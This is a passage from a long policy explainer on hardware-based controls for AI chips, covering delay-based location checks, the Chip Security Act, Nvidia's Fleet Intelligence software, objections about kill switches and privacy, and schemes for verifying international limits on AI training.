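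An update would work only if enough of the authorized parties had signed it, say five out of seven. The secure processor might require a new update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner failed to install it. Because this gives the signatories enormous power, the researchers would let an owner who rejected the latest rules return permanently to a basic version that limits only how many chips can work together. That would protect owners from ever stricter demands, but it would have the same weakness as BIS's proposal. A developer who wanted to avoid a rule about training data could switch to the basic version and link many small clusters with a method that needs little communication.

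One possible rule deals with stolen models, which most hardware measures barely affect. The secure processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only other approved chips could run them. A thief who copied the file would also need approved chips and permission to use the model on them, whereas unencrypted weights could run on any 25 chips with enough memory. The rule could not help with weights a developer had already published unencrypted, and it would have to be in force from the start of training.

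Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the design was technically feasible. They were less sure that it could be secure enough without making the chips much slower or more expensive, and they expected development to take several years. A team was building a prototype from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was a starting point for other researchers and was not meant to meet the full security requirements. Two years later, Ansari found no published figure for how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

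The researchers aimed for unusually strong security because they wanted rival governments to trust the same device. Their short *Memo* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that even a serious attempt to evade the rules would fail. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, which examines uses in international security, also see the greatest advantages in international governance. A single country regulating its own cloud companies can accept much less security, since it can send inspectors and take violators to court.

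### What is feasible in 2026

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Mechanisms rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype. The table shows the ratings for the main chip-level controls.

| Control | Starting point | Rating |
|---|---|---|
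| Location check by software | Signed reports and measured network delays | Near-term |
| Operating license | Secure startup and attestation in existing chips | Near-term on existing parts; R&D to resist a hostile state |
| Tamper-resistant count of operations | Counters meant for finding faults | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of a training run | Trusted environments on AI chips | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches spread across the chip | A detailed circuit design | Requires R&D |
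| Flexible guarantee | A design and early prototype work | Requires R&D |
| Cap on communication between chips | Fast links without the restriction | Speculative |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | No prototype | Speculative |

The ratings come from a review of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, so they can lag behind what companies are doing. Location checks were rated only "near-term" in April, and by the end of November Nvidia was requiring some customers to use them. The other controls may be further off. A trustworthy report on a training run, for example, has to account for thousands of chips over several months, whereas a location check needs an authentic signature and a measurement of delay.

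None of the measures that Ansari rates as currently deployable requires a new function in the chip. They include cloud billing records, measurements of a data center's electricity use, analysis of trade data, physical inspections and export controls. A government that needed to act this year would have to rely mostly on these measures, and could add licenses or attestation as suitable chips became available.

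A policy of hardware controls would also have to account for chips that lack the new functions. CNAS thought that a few allied countries could get controls into all cutting-edge AI chips because they dominate the supply chain. That advantage shrinks as Huawei produces more of its own processors, and Ansari warns that the most important controls could take as long to develop as the advantage lasts. Older chips will also remain in use. An H100 smuggled into China in 2024 will keep working without a license unless its owner installs the update that requires one.

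## Why did lawmakers take up location checks first?

Location checks were closer to ready in 2026 than most other chip-level controls. They would also help BIS enforce existing export rules, so Congress didn't have to agree first on which models or training runs were dangerous.

### How a delay limits distance

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. If a server sends a chip a message and receives the answer one millisecond later, the message and answer together covered at most 300 km, so the chip is at most 150 km away. Light is slower in glass fiber, so if the signals travel through fiber, the chip is at most about 100 km away.

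Suppose a server in Singapore receives an answer after 8 milliseconds.

- Farthest the chip could possibly be: 8 × 150 = 1,200 km
- Farthest it could be if the signal went through fiber: 8 × 100 = 800 km

Mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore at its nearest point, and a signal would need at least 14.7 milliseconds to get there and back. The chip is therefore not in mainland China. It might be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or anywhere else within 1,200 km.

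A fast answer proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that internet traffic took a detour or waited in a queue, or that the chip took time to compute its reply. An answer after 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in the next building on a poor connection or from one 4,500 km away. The servers therefore have to be close to the data centers they check. Even then, checks are difficult near some borders. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the answer arrived in less than a millisecond.

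The answer also has to come from the right chip, so the chip signs a random number from the server, as in remote attestation. Otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. To get the signature, that computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which would add the delay the server checks for.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that there are ways to cheat. An owner could use a fast private line to make a chip seem closer than it is, but only if the verifier has assumed the slower speeds of the public internet. For example, a verifier who assumes 60 km per millisecond would place a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds within 600 km, although on a direct fiber line it could be 1,000 km away. Assuming the speed of light prevents this but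 leaves a much larger circle in which the chip might be. A more serious attack is to take control of the server and falsify its measurements.

### What the check misses

A location check is a tool against smuggling. It doesn't show who is using a chip or what for. Chips in Singapore that a Chinese company rents will pass, and so will a chip in Ohio that someone is using to design a pathogen. Location checks therefore do very little about the misuse by individuals that worried the Senate and the White House in 2024.

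It also works only on a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, and this gap may be large. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that computers with Nvidia's chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

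A smuggler won't let a chip in Shenzhen respond to a location check, so the check helps catch him only if someone has a list of the chips that should respond. Suppose a Malaysian data center has bought 5,000 chips, and 4,200 of them respond quickly enough to show that they are nearby. The other 800 may be broken, in storage or in China, but an investigator with the list knows which serial numbers to ask about. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry that ties each chip to a particular place.

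### From a think tank to the defense bill

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed delay-based checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne. They estimated that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, figures that Avellar and Grunewald repeat. Even the upper figures total only about half a percent of the $2.4 billion in H200s and related chips that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers in a single quarter of 2026.

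Two members of Congress took up location checks in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, planned a bill to require them and to stop chips from starting up without a valid export license. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9. Világgazdaság's *Csipháború* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that Foster would introduce his own bill within weeks. Foster then became a sponsor of the House version of Cotton's bill, which had no start-up lock.

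Cotton introduced his bill two days after the Trump administration said it would rescind Biden's worldwide chip quotas. The timing helps explain the bill's appeal to Republicans. If sellers could find the chips that leaked to China, there would be less reason to restrict everyone else. According to TyN Magazine's *US politician proposes tracking export AI chips*, Cotton argued that such security measures would let the United States "continue to expand access" to its technology.

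The bill as introduced had three main parts:

- **Location verification.** Within 180 days, the Commerce Department would have to require it on every export-controlled AI chip, and every product containing one, before export.
- **Reports.** An exporter that learned that a chip had gone astray, or that someone had tampered with it, would have to tell BIS.
- **A study of further controls.** The Commerce and Defense departments would examine what other security mechanisms chips could use against smuggling.

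The bill called for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the date it became law but didn't specify a method, so a chipmaker could probably comply with software, without redesigning its chips. The study had the most potential to expand the requirements, because it could have led to some of the stronger controls that CNAS and RAND had proposed.

The White House gave location checks cautious support in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using new and existing location features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. It also called for more checks on buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion, closer work with the intelligence agencies, and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. It set no deadlines, and asking agencies to "explore" location features committed them to little. But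 a Republican administration had endorsed, at least in principle, what lawmakers from both parties were asking for.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. By December, the requirement had become more flexible. Eastland describes a version for the annual defense bill under which exported chips would need either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" able to prevent diversion. The alternative could make the law much weaker or simply more practical, depending on what the Commerce Department accepts as monitoring. A signed daily report from every chip would be good evidence, unlike a spreadsheet the customer fills in.

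Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little in the final negotiations, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. But chip provisions have been dropped from the defense bill before. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

### Nvidia changes its position

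Nvidia used to say it couldn't track its chips after selling them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, its trade group, called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tiahrt repeated that warning in November 2026.

By then, Nvidia had been building such a mechanism for about a year. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had developed software that could estimate a chip's country from how quickly it communicated with Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Nvidia presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a tool for running a data center. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that it became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

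A voluntary tool was never likely to catch smugglers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, observed that an operator could simply decline to install it. Nvidia then made it harder to decline, in two steps:

1. In early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Elsewhere the tool remained voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.
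2. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neocloud" providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did.

Nvidia announced that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The company also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites and asked Congress to give BIS's new remote-access rule a firm legal basis.

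The requirement gives honest providers a good reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said his firm would gladly promise to use the software if that helped its customers get approved for chips. But he feared the wider rules would slow sales to customers who had already passed thorough checks.

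It is less clear how well the requirement will work against dishonest providers. Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia also announced no penalty for refusing. Nvidia could stop supplying a provider that refused, but Fleet Intelligence can't switch off the chips the provider already has. Nvidia chose this limit to reassure customers worried about back doors.

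The software also has a technical gap. TecnoAndroid reports that the software runs on three generations of chips, but that the cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on the latest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200, the chips at the center of the Texas smuggling case. For those, Nvidia would rely on data from the customer's own machines, without that proof. The hardware doesn't make this gap unavoidable, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary delay check has already worked on the H100.

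Fleet Intelligence also covers few chips so far, about a ninth as many as the US government licensed for Chinese companies in the six months to May.

Three days after the announcement, the Senate hearing gave lawmakers an example of why they wanted more than a supplier's word. Huang had recently said of Megaspeed that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips. Under oath, he acknowledged that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to look inside the boxes, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put it on a no-sale list. He said he still had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled anything, but he conceded that others had smuggled computers. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", he told the senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

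Huang blamed a supply chain in which Nvidia's chips pass from one company to the next, and said it was difficult, if not impossible, to tell exactly where they end up (Alabama Public Radio, *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang*, 2026). That is a fair description of paper records, and it is also the best argument for the Chip Security Act, because a chip that can identify itself doesn't depend on the records of four successive owners. After the hearing, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as a "new piece of technology".

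### Why the idea had so few opponents in Congress

Cotton and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, rarely agree, but both support the Chip Security Act, partly because it doesn't require Congress to settle difficult questions about AI. The Romney framework would have needed a regulator to decide when a model was too dangerous to release. The Chip Security Act requires the government to establish only whether a chip is in a country where it isn't allowed, and the rules on that have existed since 2022.

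The check also interferes very little with lawful work. A chip can answer a server a few times a day while training a model or running a chatbot, and neither the chipmaker nor the government needs to see the customer's data. By contrast, the cap on communication between chips that BIS floated in 2023 might have slowed legitimate scientific computing. Because the basic version of the check needs only software and firmware, chipmakers can add it to products they are already selling.

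The measure also suits a small agency. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. Under the Act, chipmakers would do most of the tracking and notify the government when they suspected diversion, so the expense would fall largely on the industry. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) expected new compliance costs for Nvidia in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*.

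Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, thinks his old colleagues are repeating a mistake. He voted for the defense bill of 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He expects chip buyers to avoid American products too, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

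The satellite comparison is a stronger argument against the ban on Blackwell sales, which is part of the same package, than against location checks. Satellite buyers in 1998 faced delays and possible refusal. A data center in Malaysia can still have the chips if it runs a location check, and Nvidia already requires much the same of it. Huawei is also growing mostly in China, where buyers can't legally get Nvidia's best chips anyway. Tiahrt's argument would be stronger if customers came to distrust tracking itself.

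### Other ways to find out where chips went

A delay check is one of several methods available. Avellar and Grunewald use their own ratings to compare ten methods that they think the government or industry could introduce in about a year.

| Method | What the checker does | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Follows a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Low |
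| On-site inspection | Visits the data center and checks serial numbers | High | High |
| Remote video inspection | Watches through cameras installed at the site | Medium | Fairly high, during setup only |
| Guided video tour | Directs an employee who carries a camera | Medium | Fairly high |
| Random returns | Orders the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Fairly high |
| Delay check | Times the chip's signed answer | High | Low |
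| Deeper customer checks | Looks for hidden owners before a sale | Medium | Low |
| Audits of customer checks | Reviews whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | Low |
| Business cross-checks | Compares the declared use with the customer's line of business | Low | Low |
| Cloud capacity audits | Reviews how much computing power each customer received | Medium | Fairly high |

The delay check is the only method forecast to combine high effectiveness with low intrusiveness, but nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls. IAPS, where Grunewald works, has promoted the method since 2024. The check would work very well against one known trick. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with replica servers that didn't work, attached the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and had a man pose as an assistant from a local law firm when inspectors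 came. Such replicas might fool an inspector, but they would fail the delay check because they can't sign the random number it uses.

Random returns are the most interesting alternative because they need no software. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a place such as a US embassy. Even a small sample can reveal large-scale diversion. If a company has secretly sent 20% of its chips to China and BIS requests 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are still on site is 0.8^20, or about 1%. That chance is nearly the same whether the company owns 2,000 chips or 50,000.

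Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would hardly burden data centers, which already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 chips in which about 0.45% needed replacing each year. For an operator with 50,000 chips, that is 225 a year, so 20 more would make little difference. But an operator with 2,000 chips replaces only nine, so the same 20 requests would more than triple its workload. The deadline could still be evaded, since a chip can be flown from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours. The proposal therefore suggests requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the package started.

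Avellar and Grunewald would run delay checks continuously and use an inspection or video tour wherever chips stop responding. They also suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work, although no such system exists yet. To catch a Malaysian data center that rents all its chips to a Chinese developer, an auditor would have to examine how much computing power the data center had given each customer and then identify those customers.

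## What are the objections to controls inside chips?

By the end of 2026, Nvidia was requiring some foreign cloud companies to run software that reports where their chips are but can't switch them off. Many objections to chip-level controls depend on whether the control can stop a chip from running or only report its location. A false or stolen location report can do some damage, but a chip that needs someone else's permission to run can stop its owner's work altogether.

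### Can the owner defeat the control?

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that chip security research has mostly tried to protect users from outsiders. With a chip-level control, the attacker may be the user, who can keep the chip in their own building indefinitely and may have help from a government's laboratories. Much of the research on physical protection also deals with small devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure that keeps people out must also let heat escape.

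Ansari sorts the likely attackers into three groups. Companies that want to avoid a fee or a report will mostly look for flaws in software, and existing protections can stop them in principle. Well-funded criminal groups can also attack the hardware with equipment that anyone can buy. State laboratories can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but they must do so separately for each chip. A laboratory that altered one chip a day would need 68 years to alter the 25,000 chips of a frontier training cluster, and 100 such laboratories would need about eight months.

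This estimate assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the first chip that makes the others easier to break. A flaw in the shared design or firmware could expose every chip at once. Researchers have repeatedly found vulnerabilities in SGX, a protected environment built into some Intel processors. A state could also plant a weakness in a whole production run during design or manufacturing. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the defenses against such sabotage and found that no single technique was enough.

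Supporters reply that a control can be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari compares such a control to nuclear inspections, which depend on tampering leaving evidence that inspectors can find later, rather than on locks that no government could break. As with random returns, inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips to detect widespread tampering.

Inspecting seals is a good answer for a data center that admits inspectors, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips, since a buyer in Shenzhen won't let BIS examine them. For those chips, the control itself has to resist tampering, and CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) acknowledges that existing designs would need significant hardening against well-funded attackers.

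Stronger protection would also cause trouble for honest owners. Some designs permanently disable a chip when they detect an intrusion. If each enclosure raised a false alarm once a century, a cluster of 25,000 chips would lose 250 a year, or 1%. That is more than twice the 0.45% that operators replaced each year in the study Avellar and Grunewald cite. Engineers also need to reach chips to repair them, and sealed enclosures are designed to block access.

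### Back doors and kill switches

A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia rejected both in August 2025, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that building them into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", who would eventually find a way to use them. The company pointed out that its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

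Nvidia's objection to secrecy does not apply to most of the proposals. CNAS and RAND described their operating licenses publicly, and a buyer would know that the chip needed one. Most of Nvidia's examples are also irrelevant, because CNAS wanted controls only on data center AI chips. High-end chips of that kind made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. However, a hospital that rents computing power also depends on data center chips.

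The company's other objection, that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, is much harder to answer. If a cyberattack closed the license renewal office for two weeks, every chip would stop if licenses lasted one week. If they lasted 90 days and expired on different dates, about 16% of the chips would stop (14 ÷ 90), or none if all owners had renewed at least two weeks early. Long licenses therefore protect honest owners during an outage, but they also let a smuggler use the chips for three months.

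Dividing the power to issue licenses has a similar drawback. If five of seven organizations had to sign each license, a thief would need to steal five keys to forge a license. But an attacker who disabled any three of the organizations would block every renewal.

A reporting system can also fail, but its failure does less harm. An attacker who took over the location-check servers could learn roughly where chips are or make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore, but couldn't stop a chip from working. Nvidia made a similar distinction in 2025, when it said that optional software under the user's control was not a back door. Some customers now have to install Nvidia's tracking software, so it fits that description less well.

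The usual historical warning is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for telephones and other communications equipment. Introduced in 1993, it offered strong encryption, but the government could obtain the keys and listen to calls if it established its legal authority to do so. Officials said this would help them stop terrorists. Researchers found serious flaws in the system, the public objected to the surveillance, and the chip never came into wide use.

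The Clipper chip gave the government access to what people said, which a location check or an operating license doesn't require. CNAS prefers to compare hardware controls to Apple's Secure Enclave, the protected hardware that blocks unauthorized software on iPhones. People buy iPhones even though the Secure Enclave restricts what they can do with them, but they also benefit because a stolen iPhone is harder to use or resell. A data center gets no similar benefit from a license that the US government can refuse to renew, unless the license lets it buy chips that it otherwise couldn't.

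### China's reaction and the effect on sales

In late July 2025, just after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this and issued its statement against kill switches within days. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported that the company was trying to reassure regulators and the public.

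The accusation was convenient for the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors. But it had some basis, because the Chip Security Act was before Congress and American researchers had openly proposed both location checks and remote licensing. The proposals damaged Nvidia's position in China before any of them became law.

An outsider can't easily settle such a dispute by examining the chip. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies hardware auditability as probably the biggest problem with using protected computing environments to monitor AI. A chip can sign a statement about its software, but a suspicious buyer also needs to know that the circuits match the published design. An American regulator would face the same difficulty with a control in a Chinese chip.

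It is hard to say how many sales the fear of back doors has prevented. Beijing later held back most of the H200s Washington had approved, but it might have done so just to protect Huawei. Elsewhere, buyers have been waiting for every chip Nvidia can make, so few can be choosy. This could change if Huawei or another supplier begins to export good chips in quantity.

Countries that import chips may also object to American control on principle. Ansari expects many to find remote disabling unacceptable, because it would give the United States power over machines that their economies depend on. A government in Southeast Asia could plausibly accept checks that chips are still in a data center but refuse to let the United States turn them off.

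CNAS, by contrast, predicts that chip-level controls would help American companies keep customers. BIS now restricts whole categories of chips and countries because it can't see where chips go after export. These broad controls encourage foreign companies to remove American parts from their products, which CNAS calls "de-Americanization". If BIS could verify that a chip was still in Malaysia, or that it couldn't be used in a large training cluster, it could permit more exports and restrict only the dangerous ones.

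The prediction depends on the government relaxing its rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* argues that officials might need extremely high confidence in a control before they removed existing restrictions, and that a good control would more realistically keep restrictions from spreading to additional countries. In the first test, restrictions spread even though buyers accepted more monitoring. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring its official partners in Southeast Asia to use location software, and in the same month BIS extended its license requirement to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The software was still too new to have proved much.

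### What would a chip reveal, and to whom?

Some controls intrude on privacy much more than others. A location check needs only the chip's identity and how long it takes to respond, but checks across a whole fleet show how many chips a company is running and roughly where. Data on power use would also show when the chips are busy, so a rival could infer that a large training run had started. A signed count of operations would reveal how large the run was.

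Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI buy Nvidia's chips and also have projects to design their own, so a tracking requirement that covered them and sent the reports to Nvidia would give it a detailed view of its competitors. If the reports went to a government instead, one successful break-in could expose every company's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push developers to move faster and take less care over safety. It also notes that governments would presumably have to put the controls on their own military chips, which they are most secretive about.

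Governments might also misuse the controls. An official who decides which chips may run could refuse a license to a news organization that criticizes the government, or threaten to cut off a foreign country during a trade dispute. Established AI companies could press for rules that keep out smaller rivals and academic researchers. Lennart Heim and two colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, favor regulating AI through computing power but warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench inequalities of power.

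Some of this risk is avoidable. A chip could send a yes or no instead of detailed records, and the owner could see and approve each message before it leaves the building. Publishing the control's design would let outsiders check what it collects, though chipmakers worry that this would also help attackers. Courts, whistleblowers and regular public reviews could restrain the officials in charge. Authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much monitored AI chips would add to their power at home.

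The most private design would send nothing to a regulator, and the chip would enforce an agreed rule by itself, for instance by refusing to run a job above a certain size. But the chip would then need the power to stop work, which Nvidia objects to, and a mistake in the rule could halt legitimate jobs without any official knowing. Designers can't easily limit both surveillance and the chip's power over its owner, because reducing one means relying more on the other.

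### The chips already in use

A new control does nothing about chips already sold without it, and chipmakers are selling more of those chips every year. How long the control takes to become common among chips in use depends on how long chips last and how fast sales grow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes that AI chips last around three years. The table shows what share of the chips in use would have a new control if every chip sold after a certain date included it.

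| Years after the start | Steady sales, 3-year life | Steady sales, 6-year life | Sales double yearly, 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 57% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Fast growth helps because new chips soon outnumber old ones. In the last column, the fleet after one year contains four new chips for every three old ones (one from the first year of sales and two from the second), so new chips make up four-sevenths of the total. Before the start date, growth makes things worse because each year of delay adds more uncontrolled chips than the year before.

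The averages understate how long the buyers who matter most are likely to keep their chips. A company that can replace its chips freely may do so after three years, but one that can't legally buy replacements has a strong reason to keep old chips running. Feith cites a median estimate that China had received smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That would be enough for 26 clusters of 25,000 H100s each, and later changes to Nvidia's designs won't affect those chips.

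A firmware update could add some controls to existing chips, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* favors methods that don't need new hardware. But smugglers would have no reason to install the update. The turnover of chips does help regulators if each new generation fixes the flaws in the last, because attackers then have to start again every two years or so.

Development has also been slow. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that projects on the "flexible guarantee", the design whose rules could change by software update, received about $4 million in November 2024. Researchers demonstrated an early prototype that month, but no such project was active when the post appeared. The post attributes this to weak incentives, since hardware security is expensive to develop and doesn't necessarily earn much revenue.

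### Do "trusted chips" distract from policy choices?

Andreas Schumacher, a former visiting fellow at CSIS, doubts that governments should start with the chip. In CSIS's *Trusted Chips*, he argues that officials use the word "trusted" for several different goals, such as protecting data, keeping technology from adversaries and reducing dependence on subsidized suppliers. These goals can conflict, and each already has its own policy tools. A chip may be trustworthy to its owner and still be in a country where it isn't allowed. He wants governments to agree on specific goals and improve the tools they have.

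Schumacher was writing about semiconductors in general, and some of his practical objections hardly apply to AI chips. He notes that much of the semiconductor market consists of parts, such as sensors, that can't support on-chip security features, but AI processors can. He also worries about cost, but an add-on security device for a laptop sells for less than $30, and a leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

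His question about what counts as success is more useful, because the answer depends on the control's purpose. CSIS suggests that an export control agency might be satisfied with 95% compliance. If the United States exported a million controlled chips, the other 5% would be 50,000 chips, enough for two clusters that could each perform 10^26 operations in four months. BIS could reasonably call that a good result, but a government trying to prevent every secret frontier training run would have failed.

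The Chip Security Act largely meets Schumacher's standard because it specifically aims to find diverted chips. The flexible guarantee doesn't, because its designers left the choice of rules to governments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* defends this kind of work by arguing that new hardware takes years to produce, so researchers who wait for a settled policy will be too late to help. That argument is convincing for funding prototypes now but much weaker for requiring the hardware in every AI chip, because buyers would have to accept the costs and the risk of abuse before anyone could tell them which rules the chip would enforce.

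## Could chips verify an international agreement on AI?

The flexible guarantee was meant for rules that rival governments had agreed on, such as a limit on the size of training runs, but no such agreement exists. A government considering one would want evidence that its rivals were obeying it, since a country that secretly trained larger models could gain an economic or military lead. But no government would show a rival its model weights, training data and code. Inspecting the machines alone wouldn't help much, because harmful and beneficial models need the same hardware (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). A domestic regulator can demand access, but rival states have no third party they both trust, so Petrie and colleagues proposed their device as a substitute for one.

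The level of the limit largely determines how hard it is to verify. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that proposed treaties generally set lower thresholds than American or European law, from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared newer drafts in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four of these would ban training above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest would have prohibited Kimi K2.5 and would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s.

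### From declaration to inspection

Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a scheme for checking such a limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, add detail on how to find and count the chips. Together, the two proposals would work roughly as follows:

1. Each country declares its AI data centers and registers the owner and serial number of every AI chip in them.
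2. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips. Cameras and guarded exits make it hard to remove chips between visits.
3. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware copies the piece of the model's weights that is in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps a fingerprint of it that the owner can't change.
4. The owner keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights along the way. Inspectors receive only fingerprints of these records.
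5. Inspectors regularly examine a random sample of chips and check the fingerprints on them against the owner's records.
6. Intelligence agencies search for data centers that nobody declared.

The copies have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each one.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and a country owns a million chips of the H100's speed. A copy made before a run passes the limit proves nothing, so Shavit's calculation is for catching runs that reach twice the limit. If the country takes 30 days to perform the second 10^26 operations, with its chips at full speed, the numbers are:

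- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 38,600, or 3.9% of the total
- Share of those chips that make at least one copy in 30 days: 95%
- Chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence: 3.9% × 95% ≈ 3.7%
- Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding at least one: 62

Inspecting 62 chips a month would therefore probably be enough. Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the country, since each chip would face more rounds of inspection.

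To check a chip, the inspector reads its fingerprints and asks the owner which training run produced them. The owner then loads the records of that run onto a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have approved and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. These should match closely but not exactly, because hardware calculations vary slightly at random. The inspector learns from the cluster only whether the records are genuine and whether the run stayed within the limit.

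This step is the least developed. Researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test with fake training records, and Shavit leaves a reliable version as an open problem. Some tricks are easy to counter. A developer might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended, but inspectors could require every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula. Chips that do other work, such as climate modeling, are harder to deal with because the firmware can't easily tell which jobs are AI training. Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers solve this, so the scheme could rule out violations only on the chips it monitors.

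A flexible guarantee could avoid much of this work. Its secure processor would count the operations itself, or block a run that passed the limit, so nobody would need to repeat any training. But both governments would have to trust the device completely.

### Is it like inspecting nuclear material?

The usual model for such a scheme is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from an IAEA framework.

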